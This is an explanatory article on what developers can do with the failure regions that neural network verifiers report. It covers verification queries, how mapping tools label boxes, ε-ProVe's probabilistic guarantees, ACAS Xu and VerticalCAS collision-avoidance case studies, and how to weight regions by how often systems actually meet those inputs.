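# What to do with the failure regions that a neural network verifier reports

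## What a verifier reports and what a developer can do with it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a network that takes continuous measurements, such as distances and speeds, has infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier is a program that analyzes a whole set of inputs at once, either to prove that a stated requirement holds throughout the set or to find an input that breaks it. Some verifiers also divide the entire input domain into regions where the requirement holds and regions where it fails. The developer then has to decide what to do about the failure regions.

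A network can do well in tests and still have failure regions. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting anything, and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. But a verifier found inputs on which each of them would steer into a wall, and none of the more than 250 agents was safe over the whole input domain. In a separate measurement, the same five agents did collide, at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. Corsi and colleagues remark that once a verifier has found a network unsafe, "it is not clear what practitioners should do".

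### The verification query

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a condition P on its inputs, and a condition Q that describes forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for an input x that meets P and whose output N(x) meets Q. If such an input exists, the answer is SAT, short for "satisfiable", and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the network has the desired property that no input meeting P produces a forbidden output. The labels confuse newcomers because SAT sounds like good news but means that the network can produce a forbidden output.

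A network small enough to verify by hand shows how this works. Suppose a drone inspects walls, and a network with a single hidden unit sets the distance it keeps from them. The input x is the wind speed in metres per second and the output y is the distance in metres:

h = max(0, x − 4)

y = 5 − 0.5h

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The drone must keep at least 2 metres away in any wind from 0 to 12 metres per second, so P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 12 and Q is y < 2.

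A ReLU is either off or on, which gives two cases. In winds up to 4 metres per second it is off, so h is 0, y is 5 and the network does not fail. In stronger winds h is x − 4, so y is 7 − 0.5x, which drops below 2 when x exceeds 10. The network therefore fails at exactly the wind speeds above 10, up to the limit of 12, which make up one sixth of the domain.

Two cases are easy to check, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, keeps the search manageable in practice by delaying case splits. It solves the linear constraints first, lets some ReLUs be temporarily inconsistent, and splits on one only after several attempts to correct it. On networks with 300 ReLUs, the depth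 of nested splits stayed well below 300.

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are never wrong, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes entries to the field's annual competition, including one that is incomplete and one that is unsound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, is incomplete because it computes outer bounds on the network's output and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to prove anything. SobolBox samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs. The range it finds lies inside the true range, so it can miss a violation, and its developer therefore calls its "safe" verdicts high-confidence but unsound.

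Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but they add that their implementation, which uses rounded arithmetic, does not guarantee soundness. Complete verifiers also scale poorly to large networks, according to *E-Globe (2026)*, a paper on a near-exact alternative.

### One counterexample or a whole map

Most verifiers are built to decide whether a property holds, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. One counterexample is enough to show that the property fails, so there is no reason to look for a second.

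A developer learns much less from a counterexample. Another wall-inspecting drone might have a network that computes y = 3 − 0.25 · max(0, x − 2). Its distance falls below 2 metres whenever the wind exceeds 6, which is half the domain. A verifier could correctly return the same counterexample for both drones.

| Form of the answer | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Property fails | Property fails |
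| One counterexample | x = 11 | x = 11 |
| Map | Safe from 0 to 10, fails above 10 | Safe from 0 to 6, fails above 6 |

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint about real networks in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. A verifier may call two networks "unsafe" when one fails only in a small patch around the counterexample and the other fails in many widespread patches. Collecting more counterexamples only partly solves this. With a single ReLU, the output can bend only once, and the failures form one interval. With more ReLUs, counterexamples at 3 and 11 might belong to one long failure region or two short ones, and telling which requires a proof about the inputs between them.

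Marzari and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding problems. Decision means determining whether any violation exists, counting means measuring how much of the domain violates the property, and enumeration means finding which parts do. In their small example, the inputs fill a unit square and the safe part consists of two boxes. One covers the right half, and the other, in the lower left corner, is 0.24 wide and 0.49 high. Together they cover about 62 per cent of the square. Counting would give only the size of the unsafe part, about 38 per cent, whereas enumeration shows that this part is a single L-shaped piece.

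The extra information takes a lot of computation to obtain. Both counting and enumeration are #P-hard, that is, at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, so tools for large networks approximate. An exact answer is sometimes feasible for smaller networks. For example, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that also took part in the 2026 competition, can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs.

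Before using a map, a developer needs to know what "unsafe" means on it, because tools differ. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a verifier, VeRAPAk, that calls a box of inputs unsafe if it contains at least one violation. Halving the first drone's domain four times leaves a box from 9.75 to 10.5 that straddles the border at 10. Under VeRAPAk's rule, the map then shows a failure region from 9.75 to 12 metres per second, although the network behaves correctly from 9.75 to 10. Other maps are even looser. Corsi and colleagues treat any region they have not proved safe as potentially unsafe, and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses the clearer labels "certified" and "uncertified" for the two parts.

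Here, "failure region" means a connected set of inputs, usually described by boxes, on which the property fails or on which nobody has shown that it holds. What a developer should do next depends heavily on which of the two applies.

Software engineers were studying the parts of the input space where ordinary programs fail in the 1980s, before neural network verification existed. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) proposed making programs tolerate their own faults by running them again on slightly altered but equivalent inputs, which helps only if the altered input lands outside the failure region. A report version of that work, in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), also uses the term "failure region" and says that the volume, shape and distribution of these regions determine a program's probability of failure. Two-dimensional slices through the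 regions of some experimental programs were solid at the resolution of the scan, with no correct points inside. The regions varied enormously in size, and the scan of one used a grid step of 0.2 while the scan of another used a step of 0.000001.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on failure regions uses one realistic example, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system tracks nearby aircraft and advises a manoeuvre in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. Engineers call the aircraft that carries it the ownship and the other one the intruder. The system now mandatory on large airliners uses hand-written rules, while its successor family, ACAS X, uses a large table of numbers that its designers computed in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft.

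The part of ACAS Xu that concerns turns takes seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's own heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It uses these to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

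The table holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million discrete states. The original version took hundreds of gigabytes. The designers reduced it by a factor of 180 to reach this size, but it still took more than two gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on board. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed training a neural network to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. But evaluating that network took fifty times as long as a table lookup. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) therefore split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so each network needs only the other five inputs.

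In ten million simulated encounters, the 45 networks did slightly better than the table at avoiding near mid-air collisions (a probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴) and slightly worse at avoiding reversals of their own advice. But Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating even millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they point to formal verification as a way to provide that guarantee. The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had already examined with Reluplex in 2017 have 300 ReLUs each and together take up less than 3 megabytes. They are still in the 2026 competition, with ten properties and 186 queries. In these networks the advisory with the lowest score is selected, while in the 2018 compression paper it is the one with the highest, and this difference causes mistakes.

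The 45 networks are a well-studied proposal, and no regulator has approved them for flight based on this work. The FAA (2026), the aviation regulator of the United States, lists a finished industry standard for ACAS Xu, dated December 2020, and an order on detect-and-avoid equipment that it signed in February 2026. But *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains that the ACAS X logic regulators have accepted is the numeric table, and it mentions compression by neural networks only as recent research.

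### The responses

The Reluplex experiments turned up two violated properties in these networks, and the researchers responded to them in opposite ways.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst of the five scores when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and far slower than the ownship. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks it covers. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 are used when that advisory was a turn.

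Property 8 concerns a single network, which handles encounters with ample vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". When the intruder is behind and to the right on nearly the same heading, the network should repeat "weak left" or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. Simulation had already shown that the network disagreed with the table. The counterexample confirmed the disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In both cases, Reluplex supplied individual counterexamples but did not measure how far the failures extended.

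A developer can respond to a failure region in six broad ways. The first is to repair the network, changing its weights so that the property holds on the failure region while everything else changes as little as possible. Retraining is less targeted. The developer adds failing inputs to the training data, trains again and verifies the result. *Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) recommends this use of counterexamples in its guidance for safety-critical systems. Two other responses leave the network unchanged. Narrowing limits the conditions under which it may be used, while abstention makes the running system disregard the network's output inside the region and hand over to something more trustworthy. The developer can also accept the failure and release the network, recording the defect and the reasons for tolerating it. If none of these is good enough, the developer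 can withdraw the network and go back to what it was meant to replace, which for ACAS Xu would be the table.

Narrowing and abstention are easy to confuse because both aim to keep the network's bad outputs from having any effect. For the wall-inspecting drone that fails in winds above 10 metres per second, narrowing means that the operating manual forbids flights in such winds, so the drone stays on the ground. Under abstention, the drone is already in the air when its wind gauge reads 11, and the software replaces the network's distance with a fixed 5 metres.

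Narrowing the permitted conditions works only if the operator can recognise the bad conditions beforehand and avoid them, and it rules out every flight on a windy day. Abstention allows those flights but needs a monitor that detects the failure region in real time and a fallback that works there. Narrowing does not remove the need for abstention. If the drone takes off in a permitted wind of 8 and a gust of 11 hits it beside the wall, it is outside its permitted conditions, but the network will keep setting the distance unless the developer has also built in a way for the system to abstain.

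## Checking the map before acting on it

All these responses assume that the map is correct. If a tool wrongly labels a box safe, the product ships with the defect. If it wrongly labels a box unsafe, the developer may spend weeks repairing a network that was behaving correctly. Even a correct label can describe a failure that harms nobody. Before choosing a response, the developer has to find out how the tool assigned its labels, and then what each failure region means for the system.

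### How a tool draws a map

Most mapping tools start with the whole domain as one box, compute the range of outputs that the network can produce on it, and compare that range with the requirement. The box is safe if the whole range is acceptable and unsafe if none of it is. If only part of the range is acceptable, the tool cuts the box in two and examines each half in the same way. This could go on forever along the border between safe and unsafe inputs, so the developer sets a minimum box size at which the tool stops cutting and leaves the box undecided.

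The first wall-inspecting drone must keep at least 2 metres away and fails in winds above 10 metres per second. Four cuts produce this map:

| Wind (m/s) | Distance the network sets (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 1 to 5 | Mixed, cut |
| 0 to 6 | 4 to 5 | Safe |
| 6 to 12 | 1 to 4 | Mixed, cut |
| 6 to 9 | 2.5 to 4 | Safe |
| 9 to 12 | 1 to 2.5 | Mixed, cut |
| 10.5 to 12 | 1 to 1.75 | Unsafe |
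| 9 to 10.5 | 1.75 to 2.5 | Mixed, cut |
| 9 to 9.75 | 2.125 to 2.5 | Safe |
| 9.75 to 10.5 | 1.75 to 2.125 | Undecided |

Each further cut would halve the undecided strip. The border is one point with a single input, but with more inputs it becomes a line or a surface, and the number of boxes along it grows with each added input. If a tool divides every input into 100 steps, a flat border runs through about 100 boxes with two inputs and about 100 million with five.

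Tools differ mainly in how they find the range of outputs. An exact tool uses a complete verifier to check whether the box contains a bad input and whether it contains a good one, and cuts the box if it contains both. SuperSimple uses outer bounds, which make the "safe" and "unsafe" labels certain, but loose bounds leave more boxes to cut. SobolBox uses sampling, which can miss a violation.

Exact maps are hard to compute for a reason that better engineering will not remove. The hardness proof starts from #3-SAT, the problem of counting how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. A network can encode such a formula so that its bad inputs correspond to the satisfying assignments. Adding up the volumes in a complete map would give the exact size of the bad set, and from that the number of satisfying assignments. Marzari and colleagues add that even a deterministic polynomial-time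 algorithm that approximated the volume to within a constant factor would imply P = NP. In their experiments, exact counting took more than three hours for networks with only two inputs and 64 hidden units.

### What ε-ProVe guarantees

The paper's own tool, ε-ProVe, processed the same small networks in less than half a second by sampling. It draws 3,500 random inputs from each box and labels the box safe if all of them meet the requirement, or unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on the pieces, down to a minimum side length ε.

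The guarantee relies on a result that the statistician S. S. Wilks published in 1942. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box is bad, each random input is good with a probability below 0.995, and the chance that n inputs are all good is below 0.995ⁿ. For 3,500 inputs that is about 1 in 40 million. The chance of error grows with the number of boxes, so the overall confidence for m boxes is (1 − 0.995ⁿ)ᵐ. With 3,500 inputs per box, it stays above 99.9 per cent even for 10,000 boxes.

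A "safe" label from ε-ProVe therefore means that, very probably, at most 0.5 per cent of the box's volume is unsafe. This is weaker than soundness, which would rule out any violation. When Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on the 252 "safe" boxes of one small network, 250 contained no violations, but the other two had violation rates of 0.03 and 0.05 per cent. The guarantee also covers only volume, so a system may encounter inputs from the unsafe part of a box more often than that part's size suggests.

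The second part of the theorem concerns coverage, or how much of the truly safe area the map finds. If boxes with sides of at least kε can make up the safe area, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. But the theorem also requires R > 1 − εᵈ, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. For R = 0.995 and five inputs, ε must then exceed 0.34. Three boxes of side ε can't fit side by side, so k is at most 2 and the formula guarantees no coverage. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million samples per box instead of 3,500.

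The measured coverage was much better than this. Across all the benchmarks, ε-ProVe found a safe area that was on average 1.27 per cent smaller than the area given by an exact count or a large random sample. Even a small shortfall in the safe area can make the failure region look much larger than it is. On one ACAS Xu network that violates property 2, the safe share was 99.25 per cent when estimated from a million random inputs, while ε-ProVe's safe boxes covered 97.47 per cent. A developer who treated everything outside those boxes as failing would get a failure region of 2.53 per cent of the domain instead of 0.75 per cent, more than three times the sampled estimate.

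The number of boxes does not indicate the number of failure regions either. For that same network and property, five rules for choosing where to cut produced between 1,613 and 31,515 safe boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, criticise ε-ProVe for this fragmentation, which in bad cases exhausts memory. Their successor, RF-ProVe, grows many randomised decision trees from sampled inputs and collects the boxes that look pure. It draws fresh samples from any box that has too few, and discards the box if one of them turns out wrong. This gives fewer pieces than earlier methods, but pieces from different trees can overlap, so a developer cannot simply add up their volumes.

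*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also uses sampling, with regression trees, to decide where to split regions, so that the tool does not keep dividing those that are already entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It describes existing probabilistic methods as suffering from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the work grows very rapidly as inputs are added.

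### Exact regions and the limits of scale

A map can also be made of shapes other than boxes. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs, as in the drone's two cases. The inputs that fail under that on-off pattern then form a shape with flat sides. Exact reachability finds these shapes for every pattern that can occur. It leaves no inputs undecided, but in the worst case each additional ReLU doubles the work.

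Bound-then-solve methods try a fast approximation first and call an exact solver only where the approximation is inconclusive. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces one called Mosaic for requirements with curved boundaries, which standard verifiers cannot handle. Mosaic encloses the curves between straight lines and uses a standard verifier to list every region that might fail. An exact solver then discards the regions that fail only because of the straight lines. For one collision-avoidance network, the approximation alone would have left false alarms, but the exact solver removed them and proved the network safe.

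That network belongs to VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for large airliners, and it tells pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues examined eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, for encounters in which the intruder flies level. Two were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six each took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours and had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. Each of these regions is a piece with its own on-off pattern, and many neighbouring pieces may belong to a single connected failure region. For the network with the most pieces, Mosaic found the first counterexample in about two and a half minutes but needed almost five and a half hours for the full list.

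At 270 ReLUs, these were the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified. The ε-ProVe experiments used networks with up to 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and robot-navigation networks with up to 128 ReLUs and 22 inputs. Cutting each of the 22 inputs once would give four million boxes. ε-ProVe stops after 18 cuts, so at least four of the robot's inputs remain uncut in every box, and on one of these networks the map missed 5 per cent of the safe area. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only in a tiny neighbourhood around a given input.

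No such map exists for a large language model. These models have billions of parameters, and their inputs are long texts, whereas ACAS Xu takes a handful of bounded measurements. Making a map also requires writing the desired behavior as a set of permitted output numbers, and few of the things people want from language models can be written that way.

### What the labels mean

The same word on two maps can stand for quite different evidence:

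| How the tool judges a box | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact analysis | No input fails | Every input fails | Nothing, given enough time |
| Outer bounds | No input fails | Every input fails | Boxes with bounds too loose to decide |
| Sampling, as in ε-ProVe | Very probably, at most 0.5% of the volume fails | Very probably, at most 0.5% of the volume is correct | Smallest boxes with mixed samples |

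Some tools depart from this scheme. VeRAPAk labels a whole box unsafe if it contains a single bad point, and a cautious developer may add the undecided boxes to the unsafe ones. Both practices enlarge the failure region.

Merging boxes to simplify the map also makes the failure region look larger than it is. In the unit square from the previous section, the failure region is L-shaped, with an area of 0.38. The smallest single box around it covers the whole left half of the square, including the safe corner. Its area is 0.5, which is 31 per cent larger than the true region. This may be acceptable for a monitor that has to recognise the region quickly at run time. But it would mislead somebody deciding whether the network is worth repairing, and retraining on the merged box would label correct behaviour as faulty.

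With little computation, the developer can run the deployed version of the network, with its actual rounding and preprocessing, on a counterexample from each unsafe box, and can test fresh samples from the safe boxes. The developer can then use a sound verifier to check the safe boxes that matter most. Marzari and colleagues did this for two networks that ε-ProVe had found entirely safe, and the verifier confirmed both results.

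### Sorting the failure regions

A region that survives these checks still needs a diagnosis, because four quite different situations can lie behind it:

| Diagnosis | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Real defect | The output leads to harm and a better one was available | The network or the way it is used |
| Wrong or too strict property | Even a good system would violate it | The property, followed by a new map |
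| Input that cannot occur | Physics or the surrounding software rules it out | The domain, followed by a new map |
| Error that the loop corrects | Later outputs put it right before any harm | The property, so that it covers the whole course of events |

VerticalCAS has a simple example of an impossible input. One of its inputs is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and when less than 6 seconds remain, the software gives the network the value 6. A failure region at 3 seconds would be harmless, because the network never receives that value. The developer must still check that the answer for 6 seconds is right when the true time is 3. Inputs that are only rare, or that happen to be missing from the flight logs, do not count as impossible.

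Real defects also differ in severity. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does not separate marginal violations, which may be acceptable, from dangerous ones. For the first drone, winds of 10.2 and 12 metres per second lie in the same failure region. At 10.2 the drone stays 1.9 metres from the wall, which is 10 centimetres too close, but at 12 it stays only 1 metre away.

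### The conflicts in the real ACAS X tables

The designers of ACAS X had to do this kind of sorting on a large scale. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team on the airliner version. They first determined, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as an approach to within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved these "safe regions" correct with a theorem prover, assuming that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed.

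Then they looked up the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. A point counted as a conflict only if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed, so points where every advisory failed did not count against the table. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, about 15.2 billion points conflicted, or 2.3 per cent. The percentage depends heavily on which points are included. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the longer journal account, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) again found about 15 billion conflicts, but among only the 196 billion points with no earlier advisory in force, or nearly 8 per cent.

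Some of the conflicts were real defects. In one, the two aircraft would have passed each other safely, but the table told the climbing ownship not to climb. A pilot who obeyed would have had a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers were improving that part of the system as a result. The journal account describes a similar case that the developers had found in their own simulations and were correcting in a later revision.

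Many other conflicts had harmless explanations. The safe regions are defined on the assumption that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second and is designed to hold back advisories to avoid needless alarms. When the researchers turned conflicts into test encounters, the full system resolved many of them with a later advisory, so the developers tolerated some conflicts. Other conflicts were false alarms caused by pessimistic assumptions about what a pilot might do.

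Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced a looser test. An advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or a later advisory can make it safe. This cut the number of conflicts from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The remaining conflicts are more worrying, because there may be no way to correct the first advisory once the pilot has followed it. When the journal article appeared, the researchers were passing these cases to the designers as stress tests, and it was not yet known how many would lead to a change.

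Even this enormous comparison was not a proof for the whole table, because ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, and an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test and "not a verification".

### A requirement that no network could meet

A neural network has no grid points to look up, so checking it against the safeable regions requires a verifier. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this for nine VerticalCAS networks. They replaced the curved borders with straight segments and cut the regions into slices. They then ran 42,032 Reluplex queries to search for inputs where a network gives an advisory that is not safeable even though a safeable one exists.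 They found 3,957 counterexamples, and in about two thirds of them the network's advisory was "clear of conflict".

Approximating the curve with straight segments might have caused these failures, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis with segments of five lengths, placed first on one side of the curve and then on the other. Each of the ten versions gave exactly 1,476 counterexamples, so the approximation did not cause them. The pattern of the counterexamples was less reliable. They formed vertical stripes when plotted together, but only because Reluplex tends to return points on the edge of a slice.

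Some of the counterexamples were plainly real defects, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision was imminent. Many others came from the requirement itself. In some places, the region where "climb" is wrong touches the region where "descend" is wrong at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To satisfy the property, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point. Because a network only approximates the table, its switch always falls slightly to one side, and the verifier finds a counterexample in the gap. Julian and colleagues conclude that no network will meet such a requirement in every situation.

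A proposed relaxation of the property, "safeable2", checks only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. This gives the network some room to switch, but it also exempts states in which only one advisory is right, where a wrong answer can be fatal. A developer who relaxes a property in this way needs a separate argument that the exempted states are harmless, because the map will no longer show failures that can still occur in flight.

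### Errors that the loop corrects, and errors that it creates

All of the ACAS Xu properties in the previous section are open-loop, meaning they concern one output for one input. But whether a collision happens depends on a series of outputs, because the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, the sensors report new positions, and the network gives another advisory. Closed-loop verification follows this cycle, including the motion of the aircraft.

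An imperfect network can pass a closed-loop test. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained smaller VerticalCAS networks that gave the table's advisory only 94.9 per cent of the time. They divided the input space into 653,600 cells, found which advisories were possible in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, and the set never included a near mid-air collision. An open-loop comparison with the table would have flagged about one advisory in twenty, but none of these differences could lead to a near mid-air collision under the assumed dynamics.

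The proof depends on those assumptions. It still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when it differed by 6. The method treats every advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible throughout it, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe.

A three-second delay in the pilot's response created a new problem. The network advises a descent because the intruder is just above, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb and ends up above the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and the sequence can repeat until the aircraft collide. Each advisory makes sense for the aircraft's positions when it is given, so a map of single outputs could look entirely safe. A rule against reversing more than once solved the problem.

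VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, proves closed-loop safety with an open-loop check. It starts from a set of permitted control actions already proved safe for unlimited time and turns it into a property of single outputs. The safety proof then covers any network that meets this property. Mosaic checked a property of this kind on the eight VerticalCAS networks, so its failure regions are directly connected to collisions. In one example, a network's instruction to the pilot switches from climb to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

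The two networks that passed did so in an analysis that left out "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues had found. When the intruder was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search found failures in both networks too.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found in a closed-loop analysis that an aircraft guided by the 45 ACAS Xu networks can collide with an intruder, even when its sensors are perfect, it obeys the networks instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had finitely many possible inputs, and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any could begin with the aircraft out of range. The search usually found one in less than a minute. They then replayed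 these cases on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

The collisions have different causes and would need different remedies. In one, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory, so repairing the existing weights would probably not be enough. In another, the ownship is already leaving the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In a third, the measured direction of the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees just before the collision. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at the jump, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump is the cause.

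They obtained a proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. They found another collision in the original system at a slightly lower ownship speed of 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17 collisions, while those with converging altitudes averaged 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision at 882.

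## Estimating how much each region matters

A checked map can leave a developer with dozens of real failure regions and time to deal with only a few. To rank them, the developer needs to know how often the system enters each region, how often harm follows, and how serious that harm is. The total risk per encounter is

risk = Σ P(entry) × P(harm | entry) × severity

where the sum runs over the regions and P(harm | entry) is the probability of harm once the system is inside. An encounter is one meeting with another aircraft, though for other systems the unit might be a flight or an inspection. Multiplying the result by the number of encounters in a year gives the expected harm per year. Harm in an encounter that passes through two regions may count twice, so the sum errs on the high side.

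The probability of entry depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, uses the profile to calculate how often a neural network misclassifies its next input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. Nobody can evaluate this integral directly for a realistic network, so Huang divides the input space into cells, estimates how often inputs fall into each cell and the error rate within it, multiplies the two estimates, and adds up the products. On a verifier's map, the error rate is already known for many cells, since it is 0 in a box proved safe and 1 in a box proved unsafe. In an undecided box, it is between 0 and 1.

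### Volume and probability

A map also gives the volume of each region. In the NASA talk *SafeDNN*, Pasareanu equates this volume with the region's probability only when all inputs are equally likely. For any other input distribution, the method in the talk divides the domain into histogram cells and weights each cell by its probability.

On the first wall-inspecting drone's map, the unsafe box from 10.5 to 12 metres per second fills 12.5 per cent of the domain, and the undecided strip below it fills another 6.25 per cent. Suppose the wind during inspections follows a bell curve with a mean of 6 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1.5. The unsafe box then has a probability of 0.13 per cent and the undecided strip 0.49 per cent, so the drone gets too close in 0.13 to 0.62 per cent of inspections. Going by volume, the developer would have expected at least 12.5 per cent.

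Volume becomes even less informative as the number of inputs grows. A region that covers the middle half of every input's range fills 3 per cent of a domain with five inputs but only one four-millionth of a domain with 22. A robot that usually operates near the middle of every range would still spend most of its time in that region. About 90 per cent of the volume of a 22-input domain has at least one input in the top or bottom 5 per cent of its range, and many of those combinations may never occur.

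The developer can replay recorded encounters against the map and count how many enter each failure region. This works with any number of inputs and does not require estimating the whole profile. A histogram of the profile with ten bars for each of five inputs would have 100,000 cells, too many to fill from a modest flight log. The aircraft that made the recordings need not have carried the network, as long as using the network would not have changed the encounters much.

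### Inputs along a trajectory

The formula counts encounters rather than single inputs because successive inputs are closely related. A collision-avoidance network that gives advice every second receives 60 inputs in a one-minute encounter. If they were 60 independent random points, the encounter would have a 91 per cent chance of hitting a region that fills 4 per cent of the domain. A real encounter follows a single path, which may miss the region or stay inside it for many seconds.

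Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied this effect in two conventional programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. All 30 of the faults he analysed had contiguous failure regions. When he fed the programs independent random inputs, the chance of failure stayed constant. When he instead changed each input by only a small random step per cycle, as a real plant might, the chance of failure fell the longer a program had run correctly. Right after a failure, the inputs are close to the failure region, and a long run of correct outputs suggests they have moved away.

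Bishop also simulated a failure region that filled 10 per cent of the input space. With independent inputs, a program would average nine correct cycles between failures. When the inputs moved by at most 3 per cent of their range per cycle, the average was more than 100. After 100 correct cycles, the expected number of further correct cycles was more than 1,000, and it eventually levelled off above 5,000. The overall share of failing cycles does not depend on the step size, so the failures come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. A short trial can easily fall within a quiet period and miss a very large region.

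When inputs change gradually, they can enter a failure region only from within one step of its surface, so the survival time depends on the region's surface area and the step size rather than on its volume. A thin slab across the whole domain has far more surface than a compact cube of the same volume. In Bishop's simulations, the shape of the region alone could change the average survival time by a factor of ten. Failures also come sooner when inputs change faster, and Bishop points out that conditions change fastest when software matters most, for example when a pilot aborts a landing.

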